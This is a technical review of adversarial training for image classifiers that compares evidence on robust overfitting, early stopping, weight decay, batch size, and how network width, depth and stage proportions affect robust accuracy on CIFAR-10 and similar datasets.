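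Some schedules avoid robust overfitting by spending little time at low learning rates. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) halves the rate every epoch after epoch 75, so ten epochs later the rate is about a thousandth of its earlier value and training has almost stopped. *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (2020) reports that long stretches at a constant rate add to overfitting and that shorter runs reduce it. Rice and colleagues found that a 50-epoch cyclic schedule with single-step attacks ended at 46.8% robust accuracy, close to the 46.3% peak of a 200-epoch run. The cyclic schedule also overfitted when run for too many epochs.

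Robust overfitting also depends on the loss function. In *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023), a one-cycle schedule still led to robust overfitting with the usual cross-entropy loss, but not with a rescaled squared loss.

### Early stopping as the baseline

Early stopping became the baseline because it matched the gains of more elaborate methods. The best known of these was TRADES, proposed by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues in 2019, which adds a penalty to the clean loss when an attack changes the network's predictions. Pang and colleagues point out that the TRADES code itself stopped training one epoch after the first learning-rate drop, when robust accuracy was close to its peak. The published result was 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, an apparently large improvement over ordinary adversarial training.

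When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of a full schedule, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Their best checkpoint from ordinary adversarial training, tested with the same architecture and attack as in the TRADES paper, reached 57.7%, slightly above the published TRADES result.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy uses data that should be reserved for the final evaluation. Rice and colleagues showed that a small validation set is enough. They held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose the ResNet-18 checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. This checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen by test accuracy.

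They also tuned several other remedies on the same architecture, including cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Remedy | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Weight decay | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% |
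| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

The row for weight decay has two final figures because Rice and colleagues give different values in two tables. By either figure, weight decay alone was worse than early stopping. Very strong weight decay prevented overfitting, but the network then fitted even the training images poorly.

The checkpoint that early stopping selects for robust accuracy often does not have the best clean accuracy. In Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, clean accuracy was 82.67% at the most robust checkpoint and 84.91% at the end of training.

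### The label-noise account

Adversarial training gives each attacked image the label of the original. Dong and colleagues argue that this label fits the attacked image less well. Suppose an attack makes photographs of cats ambiguous, so that each should be labelled "cat" with 90% probability and "dog" with 10%. Training still labels them all "cat", so about one label in ten is wrong by Dong and colleagues' definition. Networks that memorise wrong labels do worse on new images, and robust overfitting would be an example of this.

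They derive a lower bound on the share p of wrong labels for an attack that follows the gradient of the true label probabilities. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)·σ₁/L − (ε²/4)·σ₂ − √(log(2/δ)/(2N))

Here N is the number of training images and q is the average probability of the correct label on clean images. L limits how fast that probability changes with the input, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the probability's smallest and largest curvatures near an image. When the perturbation budget ε is small, the bound grows with ε and with the ambiguity of the clean images, 1 − q.

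The bound requires σ₁ to be positive, meaning the probability of the correct label curves upwards in every direction. This is a strong assumption, because a probability normally curves downwards near its peak. The wrong labels also differ from ordinary labelling mistakes. In the cat example, every image still has its most likely label, but training wrongly treats that label as certain.

The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and ran standard training on the resulting fixed set. The network overfitted, but networks trained on the original images or on images with Gaussian noise, even of size 80/255, did not. In adversarial training, overfitting was weaker with smaller budgets and with a subset of images that other networks classified with high confidence.

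They then softened the labels by mixing each original label with the prediction of an already adversarially trained network. They chose the mixing proportion and how much to spread out the predictions based on the fit to attacked validation images. The table gives a ResNet-18's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Data | Ordinary labels, best / last checkpoint | Softened labels, best / last checkpoint |
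|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% / 41.42% | 49.05% / 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% / 19.75% | 26.36% / 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% / 15.40% | 18.29% / 18.39% |

Softer labels almost removed the decline and raised the peak, but they required training a second network. Labels are clearly part of the problem, but softening them could help for reasons other than correcting wrong labels.

### Later explanations

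Wang and colleagues object that explanations based on memorising random labels cannot account for the near absence of overfitting in standard training. Dong and colleagues can answer that standard training does not alter the images, so their labels stay accurate. Label noise alone does not explain the timing, however, because attacked images have the same copied labels before and after a learning-rate drop. Wang and colleagues' test on misclassified training images supplies a reason why the network memorises these labels only after the drop.

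They propose that memorising these images creates new weaknesses. Suppose that, before the drop, an attacker makes the network mistake a training image of a cat for a dog by adding non-robust features of dogs. After the drop, the network memorises the attacked image as a cat and so learns to associate those dog features with "cat". Test images of dogs contain such features too, so an attacker can more easily make the network classify them as cats.

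If this is right, a network that often mistook class A for class B on training images before the drop should more often mistake B for A on test images afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between these two kinds of error rose after the drop and stayed close to zero without one. They describe the process as a contest between the attacker and the training procedure, in which a lower learning rate gives training the advantage. Dong and colleagues' experiment with fixed attacked images suggests that overfitting does not require an ongoing contest, although they used a larger budget and only 5,000 images.

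Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, offer another reason why soft labels help. Some features belong to more than one class, as wheels do to cars and trucks. Wheels help the network distinguish a car from an animal, but they also raise its score for "truck". Early in training, relying on wheels still lowers the loss overall. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels, because when the label is simply "car", any probability assigned to "truck" increases the loss. A soft label allows some probability for both classes, so it penalises reliance on wheels less.

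To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each feature in the last layer contributes to each class's score on attacked test images, then compared these contributions between classes. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, the similarity rose until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and had fallen by the end. With soft labels, the best and last checkpoints differed little. These results fit their explanation, but the similarity and robust accuracy could also have fallen together for another reason.

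Wei and colleagues found that overfitting was worse at a perturbation budget of 8/255 than at 2/255, as both their account and the label-noise account predict. Wang and colleagues tried budgets up to 20/255 and found that overfitting peaked at around 10/255 and then weakened. Label noise that simply grows with the budget would not produce that peak, but the two results are compatible if a very strong attack also makes the images harder to memorise.

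### Weight decay at the best checkpoint

In Rice and colleagues' experiments, weight decay could not replace early stopping, but they tried only widely spaced values, starting at 0.0005. Pang and colleagues compared smaller values and took the best checkpoint of each run, so their comparison already included early stopping. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

| Network and weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
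|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WRN-34-10, 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WRN-34-10, 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20, 0.0001 | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| WRN-34-20, 0.0002 | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| WRN-34-20, 0.0005 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the WRN-34-10's AutoAttack accuracy by almost 6 points but its clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. Clean accuracy alone would therefore give a designer almost no reason to choose the more robust network.

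With smaller weight decay, the network learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. The runs with weight decay of 0.0001 and 0.0002 had already begun to overfit by the time the learning rate dropped at epochs 100 and 105, so the drops may have come too late to give them the usual gain.

Pang and colleagues tested this by repeating those two runs with drops at epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting began. Both networks matched the clean accuracy of the one trained with weight decay of 0.0005, but their robust accuracy was still lower. A badly timed drop therefore cannot explain the whole gap. The decline after the peak cannot explain it either, because the main comparison uses the best checkpoints. Each run kept the same weight decay throughout, so the control does not show when weight decay has its effect. It also covers only one architecture, and the paper plots the results without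 giving exact figures.

Stronger weight decay may help by making the network's predictions change more gradually between classes. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measured this along a line from an image to an adversarial example of another class. Boundary thickness is the length of the part of the line where the difference between the two classes' predicted probabilities lies between two fixed values, such as 0 and 0.75.

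One study trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially for 400 epochs, changing one setting at a time. Stronger weight decay and a larger initial learning rate both gave thicker decision boundaries and a smaller gap between training and test robust accuracy. In standard training, the boundary became thinner after each learning-rate drop.

However, thickness can change without any change in robustness. For a linear classifier with weights w, the thickness between 0 and 0.75 is about 1.95/‖w‖₂. Halving all the weights doubles the thickness but does not change the perturbation an attacker needs. Weight decay may therefore increase thickness partly by making predictions less confident. Pang and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that weight decay improves robustness because they come from AutoAttack, which depends much less on confidence.

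### When settings look like better methods

Of the 21 published methods that Pang and colleagues surveyed, four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Among those with scheduled learning-rate drops, the first drop came anywhere from epoch 38 to epoch 150. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256.

TRADES shows how much this can distort a comparison. Its original code used a weight decay of 0.0002. Pang and colleagues retrained it with 0.0005, and its AutoAttack accuracy rose by 2.0 to 3.8 points, depending on the network, the budget and how batch normalization was applied during attacks. The following results are for a WRN-34-10 at 8/255, with the same treatment of batch normalization throughout:

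| Weight decay | Ordinary adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

The apparent advantage of TRADES over ordinary adversarial training depends on the weight decay used for each. With equal weight decay, TRADES is ahead by about 2 points. If TRADES used 0.0005 and ordinary adversarial training used 0.0002, TRADES would appear to be ahead by 5.1 points. With the values reversed, ordinary adversarial training would be ahead by 1.3 points.

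Weight decay mattered less in two faster forms of adversarial training. FastAT uses single-step attacks, and FreeAT saves time by reusing gradient computations. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.1 percentage points in a 15-epoch FastAT run and by 1.4 points in a 24-epoch FreeAT run. The effect may be smaller because short runs overfit less, but other differences between the methods could also explain it.

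### Batch size and learning rate

Pang and colleagues also varied the batch size, either keeping the learning rate at 0.1 or scaling it in proportion to the batch size. At a batch size of 512, for example, the scaled rate was 0.4. The table gives accuracy under 10-step PGD.

| Batch size | ResNet-18, rate fixed / proportional | WRN-34-10, rate fixed / proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 51.31% / 52.48% | 54.69% / 54.86% |
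| 128 | 53.58% | 56.60% |
| 256 | 52.20% / 52.52% | 52.90% / 56.09% |
| 512 | 50.69% / 53.36% | 50.17% / 55.49% |

At a fixed learning rate, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered the WRN-34-10's robust accuracy by more than 6 points. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size recovered most of the loss. Clean accuracy again did not reflect the loss, since it was 86.07% at a batch size of 128 and 86.29% at 512 with the fixed rate.

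Weight decay may explain part of this result, because it shrinks the weights once per step and larger batches mean fewer steps per epoch. At the same learning rate, a batch size of 512 with a weight decay of 0.0005 shrinks the weights about as much per epoch as a batch size of 128 with a weight decay of 0.000125. The WRN-34-10's accuracy at batch size 512 was 50.17%, between its results at batch size 128 with weight decay of 0.0001 (49.45%) and 0.0002 (52.08%). The result at batch size 256 fits this pattern.

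The match could be a coincidence, because larger batches also make the gradients less noisy and reduce the number of updates. Repeating the fixed-rate runs with weight decay raised in proportion to batch size would show how much of the loss comes from weaker shrinkage.

### Adaptive weight decay

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, let weight decay vary during training. At each step t they set it to

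λₜ = c·‖∇L‖/‖θ‖

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ, and c is a constant that the designer chooses. They then smooth λₜ slightly over successive steps. This keeps the pull of weight decay at a fixed fraction of the pull of the loss. With c = 0.022 and weights of length 7.11, a gradient of length 1 gives a weight decay of about 0.003, and a gradient of length 0.1 gives about 0.0003.

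They trained with 7-step PGD for 200 epochs, kept 10% of the training images for validation, and searched for the best fixed and adaptive values on each dataset. The table gives results for a WRN-28-10 on the first three datasets and a ResNet-18 on the others, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Data | Clean accuracy, fixed / adaptive | Robust accuracy, fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.31% / 87.08% | 45.19% / 50.03% |
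| CIFAR-100 | 60.15% / 61.39% | 22.53% / 27.15% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.87% / 48.46% | 16.73% / 19.74% |
| SVHN | 92.04% / 93.04% | 44.16% / 47.10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.96% / 85.42% | 78.73% / 79.24% |
| Flowers | 90.98% / 90.39% | 32.35% / 39.22% |

Adaptive weight decay raised robust accuracy on all six datasets and clean accuracy on all but one. It also produced much smaller weights, with a norm of 7.11 on CIFAR-10 compared with 35.58 under the best fixed weight decay. With batch normalization, smaller weights also raise the effective learning rate, so the gain may not come only from less memorisation.

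The baseline is fairly weak. The best fixed weight decay on CIFAR-10 gave only 45.19%, while Pang and colleagues reached 52.19% with a fixed weight decay of 0.0005. The adaptive result, 50.03%, is also below theirs. The figures are not directly comparable, because Pang and colleagues used a somewhat deeper network and a schedule with sudden learning-rate drops.

Tuning the fixed weight decay further also narrows the gap with adaptive weight decay. On CIFAR-100, Ghiasi and colleagues added ASAM, an optimiser designed to find weights at which small changes leave the loss low. Robust accuracy was 22.55% with a fixed weight decay of 0.0005, 26.38% after they retuned it to 0.0028, and 29.54% with adaptive weight decay. Retuning the fixed value was therefore enough to get more than half of the 7-point gain over the original setting.

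### Extra data and current practice

More training images greatly reduce robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 photographs, with labels predicted by a standard classifier, to the CIFAR-10 training set. The steady decline in robust accuracy largely disappeared, and the best checkpoint of a ResNet-18 reached 59.8% robust accuracy, 6.5 points more than without the extra images. But robust accuracy still varied by almost 10 points between epochs late in training, so choosing a good checkpoint remained important.

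Extra data can also change which schedule works best. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* reports that halving the learning rate every epoch after epoch 75 worked best when training on CIFAR-10 alone. With the 500,000 extra images, overfitting was much less severe and a cosine schedule worked best. A schedule that cuts training short seems useful mainly when data is scarce.

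Both results are for real photographs. Ghiasi and colleagues list synthetic images among the proposed remedies for robust overfitting but do not test them. If the label-noise account is right, the benefit of synthetic images should depend on their quality as well as their number, because images that do not clearly belong to their labelled class would worsen the overfitting.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training. It describes early stopping and weight averaging (combining the weights from different points in training) as partial remedies. *Does Order Matter* (2026) links the wider difficulty to data, since learning to classify attacked images can require far more labelled examples than ordinary learning.

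The usual settings have changed little. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) trains ResNet-18 networks for 110 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005 and an initial learning rate of 0.1, which drops tenfold at epochs 55, 75 and 90. It then selects the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. These settings are close to Pang and colleagues' default recipe from 2020, apart from the earlier learning-rate drops and a batch size of 256.

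*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes giving the attacker an objective based on the margin between the scores of the correct class and a wrong one, rather than having it maximise the training loss. The paper reports in one place that this eliminates robust overfitting and in another that it mitigates it. Even mitigation would suggest that robust overfitting depends on the attacker's objective as well as on the learning rate and weight decay.

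## Adversarial training: width and depth

After adversarial training, larger networks are usually more robust, but how much they gain depends on where the extra weights go and on the other settings. When Mądry and colleagues widened a ResNet tenfold for CIFAR-10, both clean and robust accuracy rose. They argued that a network needs a more complicated decision boundary to classify an image correctly under every allowed perturbation than to classify only the original correctly. Wide ResNets then became the usual choice. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that in earlier work they beat ordinary ResNets by about 3 to 5 points of robust accuracy.

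Because widening also adds weights and compute, some later researchers held one of these fixed while they changed the network's shape.

### Clean accuracy and stability

In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Boxi Wu, Jinghui Chen and colleagues split the adversarial training loss for each image into two parts:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x, y) ]

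The first part is the loss on the unaltered image, and the second is the most an attacker can add to it. The regularisation strength β sets how heavily training penalises the second part. At β = 1, the losses on the unaltered image cancel, leaving Mądry and colleagues' objective. TRADES replaces the second part with its own penalty and usually uses β = 6.

Wu and colleagues trained a WRN-34-1 and a WRN-34-10 with TRADES at β = 6. The wider network had a lower loss on unaltered images, but attacks increased its loss more. Wu and colleagues also split robust accuracy into its two conditions, that the network classifies an image correctly and that the attack does not change the prediction. Perturbation stability, which Fahradyan and colleagues call consistency, is the share of images whose prediction the attack does not change, whether or not that prediction is correct.

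The table gives results for TRADES on CIFAR-10 at β = 6 and at the best β for each width. The attack was 20-step PGD at 8/255, and each value is the average of three runs.

| Network | β | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| WRN-34-1 | 9 | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| WRN-34-5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
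| WRN-34-5 | 12 | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| WRN-34-10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| WRN-34-10 | 18 | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At β = 6, increasing the width from 1 to 5 raised clean accuracy by 8 points and lowered stability by 1 point, so robust accuracy rose a lot. Increasing it from 5 to 10 lowered stability by another point but raised clean accuracy by only half a point, and robust accuracy fell slightly. When each width used its best β, the widest network was again the most robust.

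The fall in stability makes wide networks look more fragile than they are. An attack that pushes an image away from its correct label rarely changes a prediction that is already wrong. The table implies that at β = 6, about 91% of the WRN-34-1's wrong predictions were stable, compared with 63% of its correct ones. A narrow network therefore scores higher on stability partly because it makes more mistakes. The share of correct predictions that survived the attack was almost the same at widths 5 and 10, at 64%. In ordinary adversarial training (β = 1), however, this share fell from 62% at width 1 to 59% at widths 5 and 10.

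The small loss of robust accuracy from width 5 to width 10 may also be specific to PGD. Wu and colleagues tested the same settings with a Carlini–Wagner attack, FAB and Square Attack. Under all three, the WRN-34-10 was already 0.5 to 0.9 points more accurate than the WRN-34-5 at β = 6. Raising β to 18 added 2.1 points to the WRN-34-10's accuracy under PGD in these tests, but only 0.4 to 1.4 points under the other attacks.

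### Local Lipschitzness and a width-adjusted penalty

Wu and colleagues attribute the lower stability to a steeper loss near an image. They measure this steepness with the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest length the loss gradient reaches within the perturbation budget. An attack can raise the loss by at most ε times this constant. For example, if the gradient's ℓ1 length never exceeds 10, an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can add at most about 0.31 to the loss.

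They estimated the constant during adversarial training by taking the largest gradient norm among the ten attack steps, and found that it was generally larger in wider networks. They also derived an upper bound on the gradient norm that grows with the square root of width, but this bound alone does not show that wider networks must have steeper losses.

If wider networks need a larger β, a designer who tunes β on a small network and reuses it on a large one will lose some robustness. Tuning it on the large network is expensive. Wu and colleagues therefore tuned β on a network with half the base width, and recorded the ratio of the clean loss to the loss added by the attack at the end of training. The best β was 6 and the ratio was 30. Their method, Width Adjusted Regularization, then changes β while a wide network trains so as to keep the same ratio:

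βₜ = max(βₜ₋₁ + 0.1·(30 − clean loss / added loss), 0)

If an attack adds relatively more to the loss, the ratio falls below 30 and β rises. On a WRN-34-10, β ended at 16.43 and robust accuracy under PGD was 56.46%, almost the same as with the best β from a manual search. The method took 50 GPU-hours, including tuning on the small network, compared with 192 for the manual search.

This WRN-34-10 reached 54.73% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES model. Part of that gain may have come from other settings, since Pang and colleagues got 53.83% from TRADES with the same architecture just by using a weight decay of 0.0005.

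### A smaller last stage

A Wide ResNet groups its blocks into three stages. Between stages, the network halves the height and width of its feature maps and doubles the number of channels. In a standard Wide ResNet, each stage therefore needs about the same amount of computation, but the last stage has about three quarters of the weights.

Huang, Wang and colleagues varied the stages of a WRN-34-10 separately. The standard version has three stages, each with five blocks (5-5-5) and a widening factor of 10 (10-10-10). They built 125 networks, covering every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 blocks per stage, and trained each one on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training.

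The standard network ranked 45th under 20-step PGD. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and half as many weights as the standard one. All of the top five had only one or three blocks in the last stage. Some networks with more than 80 million weights were less robust than others with 20 million. Among networks with about 20 million weights, robust accuracy varied by about 6 points depending on how the blocks were distributed across the stages.

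They then changed one stage at a time. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Narrowing the stages had similar effects, though cutting the last stage's widening factor to 2 was too much.

| Network | Weights | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard WRN-34-10 | 46 million | about 52% |
| 9-7-1 blocks | 22 million | about 54% |
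| Widths 10-10-4 | 17 million | 54.99% |
| 5-5-1 blocks and widths 10-10-2 | about 14 million | about 52% |
| No last stage | – | about 50% |

Some of the lead of the best of the 125 networks is probably luck, since the ranking used the same test images as the reported scores. But the pattern appears across the top five networks and in the one-stage experiments, so it does not depend on a single lucky run.

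Huang, Wang and colleagues also explain their results by Lipschitzness, which they measured as how far an attack moves the network's outputs relative to the size of the input change. Shrinking the last stage reduced this sensitivity and raised stability. Narrowing the second stage also reduced sensitivity but did not improve stability, clean accuracy or robust accuracy. Low sensitivity is therefore not enough, and the network also seems to need plenty of capacity in its early stages to fit the attacked images.

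The benefit of size was small once the proportions were right. Scaling the 10-10-4 network changed its robust accuracy as follows:

| Widths | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-2.5-1 | 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 5-5-2 | 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 10-10-4 | 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 15-15-6 | 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
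| 20-20-8 | 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

Increasing the number of weights from 4 million to 68 million added only 1.3 points. The 4-million-weight network was already more robust than the standard WRN-34-10, which is about eleven times as large.

The largest network in the table, WRN-34-R, has almost as many weights as a WRN-34-12 but was more robust under AutoAttack with each training method tested. One of these methods, MART, is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently.

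| Training | WRN-34-12, best / last checkpoint | WRN-34-R, best / last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 49.18% / 46.06% | 50.03% / 46.75% |
| TRADES | 51.83% / 48.48% | 53.46% / 50.90% |
| MART | 51.21% / 47.68% | 52.48% / 49.90% |
| With 500,000 extra images | 60.96% / 60.90% | 61.56% / 61.49% |

WRN-34-R has about as many weights as WRN-34-12, but it needs 19.1 billion operations to classify an image, compared with 9.6 billion. It is slower because more of its weights are in the early stages, which apply each weight at many more positions in the image. The 10-10-4 network is better evidence that a small last stage improves robustness, because it is more robust than the standard network despite having fewer weights and needing fewer operations.

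The same rule raised the best AutoAttack result by 0.8 points for VGG-11 and by 0.2 points for DenseNet-121, a network in which each layer feeds many later ones. The result for a third design is unreliable because its AutoAttack and Carlini–Wagner figures are identical to the DenseNet's, probably through a copying error.

### Depth against width at equal cost

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, compared twelve combinations of depth and width on CIFAR-10, with and without 500,000 extra photographs. They trained each network twice and tested whichever run had the higher robust accuracy on validation images. Their attack combined two parts of AutoAttack with a method that targets each wrong class in turn. Each cell gives robust accuracy without the extra photographs, then with them.

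| Layers | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% / 58.41% | 51.79% / 59.81% | 51.78% / 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% / 58.52% | 51.12% / 59.61% | 52.91% / 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% / 59.47% | 52.18% / 60.44% | 53.19% / 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% / 59.40% | 52.74% / 60.56% | 53.24% / 61.14% |

Without extra photographs, doubling the width from 10 to 20 added 1.3 points on average, and going from 28 to 46 layers added 1.2. Adding the layers took fewer weights for a similar gain, since it multiplied the number of weights by about 1.75, while doubling the width multiplied it by four. With the extra photographs, doubling the width added 1.8 points and adding the layers added 1.0.

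WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 come closest to a comparison of depth and width at equal compute. Both took about 5 hours to train and have roughly 145 million weights. The deeper network, WRN-46-15, was 0.96 points more robust without extra photographs and 0.66 points more robust with them. Ten runs of WRN-28-10 had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so the 0.96-point difference is probably real, but the 0.66-point difference is less certain.

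In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) looked for the best balance of depth and width at a fixed number of operations. They trained more than 1,200 networks, most of them with TRADES. In separate searches over 343 depth settings and 512 width settings, neither total depth nor total width was closely related to robustness, and their distribution across the network's three stages mattered more. The most robust networks had blocks in a ratio of about 2:2:1 and widening factors in a ratio of about 2:2.5:1.

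They then traded depth for width while keeping these proportions and the number of operations fixed. Their measure of shape was

r = total blocks / (total blocks + total of the three widening factors)

Robust accuracy rose until r reached about 0.7, the recommended 7:3 ratio of depth to width, and fell quickly beyond it. The ratio compares the number of blocks with the sum of the widening factors, not layers with channels. A WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, so r is only 12/(12 + 30), or 0.29. WRN-A1, the recommended network that needs similar compute, has 14, 14 and 7 blocks and widening factors of 5, 7 and 3, so r is 35/(35 + 15), or 0.7.

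WRN-A1 was more robust than WRN-70-16, even though WRN-70-16 needs about eight times as many operations and has 14 times as many weights. In the same experiments, scaling up the standard design from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack only from 51.66% to 52.80%.

Their best networks also use a redesigned block, so only part of the gain comes from shape. They estimate that the new block alone adds about 3 points, the scaling rule alone about 2.5, and the two together at least 3.5. The smallest of these networks reached 54.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the largest, which uses nearly eight times as many operations, reached 56.29%.

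### Whether the results agree

Both groups that varied the stages found that a small last stage helps, one using ordinary adversarial training and the other TRADES. Adding depth also gave more robustness than adding width, at an equal number of weights and equal training time in Gowal and colleagues' comparison and at an equal number of operations in Huang, Lu and colleagues'. The exact ratio has less support. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 have r values of about 0.32 and 0.17, so that comparison supports moving from a very wide design to a deeper one but doesn't test whether 0.7 is best.

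The main weakness of these comparisons is their regularisation. Huang, Lu and colleagues compared shapes at β = 6 and a weight decay of 0.0002. If wider networks need a larger β, as Wu and colleagues found, using the same β for every shape favours narrow ones. The weight decay may also favour them. In Pang and colleagues' results, doubling the width of a WRN-34-10 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.3 points at a weight decay of 0.0002 and by 1.1 points at 0.0005. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 without changing the width increased accuracy by 3.5 points.

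The 7:3 ratio may therefore be the best shape for one training recipe rather than in general. Testing this would require tuning β and weight decay separately for each shape and then comparing the networks at equal compute, which none of these groups did.

Some evidence suggests that the advantage shrinks under a stronger training recipe. On RobustBench, WideResNet-A4, which has the recommended shape, has 65.79% robust accuracy with extra data. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16, which needs about as many operations, has 65.87%. The two training recipes differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

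Lipschitzness explains the effect of width better than the effect of depth. The theoretical upper limits on a network's sensitivity grow with depth as well as width, yet the deeper networks here were more robust. Depth also does not help with every kind of training. After standard training, Galloway and colleagues' VGG networks were less robust with 13 layers than with 8.

### Training curves and single checkpoints

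Most of these comparisons use one checkpoint per network, so they cannot show when in training a network's shape starts to matter. Gowal and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest validation robust accuracy for each depth and width, and Huang, Lu and colleagues give one robust accuracy per network under each attack, averaged over repeated runs. Huang, Wang and colleagues report both the best and the last checkpoint in their final tests. WRN-34-R is ahead at both, so its advantage does not depend on early stopping. It still shows robust overfitting, however. In ordinary adversarial training, its robust accuracy fell 3.3 points from the best checkpoint to the last, about as much as that of WRN-34-12.

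Wu and colleagues plotted clean accuracy, stability and robust accuracy over the epochs for several widths. Stability declined gradually during training, as expected, since an untrained network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable. They found that robust overfitting came mainly from this loss of stability rather than from a loss of clean accuracy.

Width can also change the shape of the curve, as it did in Dong and colleagues' long runs at a constant learning rate. Comparing only the best checkpoints would hide this difference, and the result of comparing the last checkpoints would depend on the length of the run.

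### Size against data and training length

More data changes how much a larger network can gain. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on synthetic images of the CIFAR-10 classes. The training sets ranged from 5 million to 100 million images, and the networks saw almost every image only once. They recorded the loss throughout training and fitted formulas that predict it. The simplest form is

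loss = E + A/Nᵖ + B/D^q

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, p and q are constants estimated from the runs. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. In a fuller version, E and B depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

A training run needs about 7,822·N·D operations, so at a fixed compute budget C a larger network has to train on fewer images. Minimising the loss under this limit gives

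N ∝ C^(q/(p+q)) and D ∝ C^(p/(p+q))

With high-quality images, the exponents were about 0.48 for weights and 0.52 for images, so the best use of 100 times the compute is about 9 times the weights and 11 times the images. A second fitting method gave exponents for weights and images of 0.56 and 0.43 with high-quality images, and 0.73 and 0.27 with the worst ones. When extra images are poor, it is better to use more of the compute for a larger network.

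By this standard, one of the most robust networks of 2023 was too large for its training set. This WRN-70-16 had 267 million weights and reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million weights on more images and reached 71.59%. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the operations to classify an image. The researchers calculate that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss.

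The two networks differ in shape as well as size. The WRN-70-16 has an r of 0.41, while the WRN-82-8 has an r of 0.62, much closer to the recommended 0.7. Some of the gain could come from the deeper, narrower design, since the formula depends on the number of weights but not on how they are arranged.

Longer training helps when it brings new images, but repeating the same ones can reduce robustness. Gowal and colleagues found that training for 400 epochs instead of 200 lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points on CIFAR-10 alone. With 500,000 extra photographs, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered it by 1.43 points. Training on the largest synthetic set in the scaling study is as long as 2,000 ordinary epochs, but few images are repeated, so the network has much less opportunity to memorise them.

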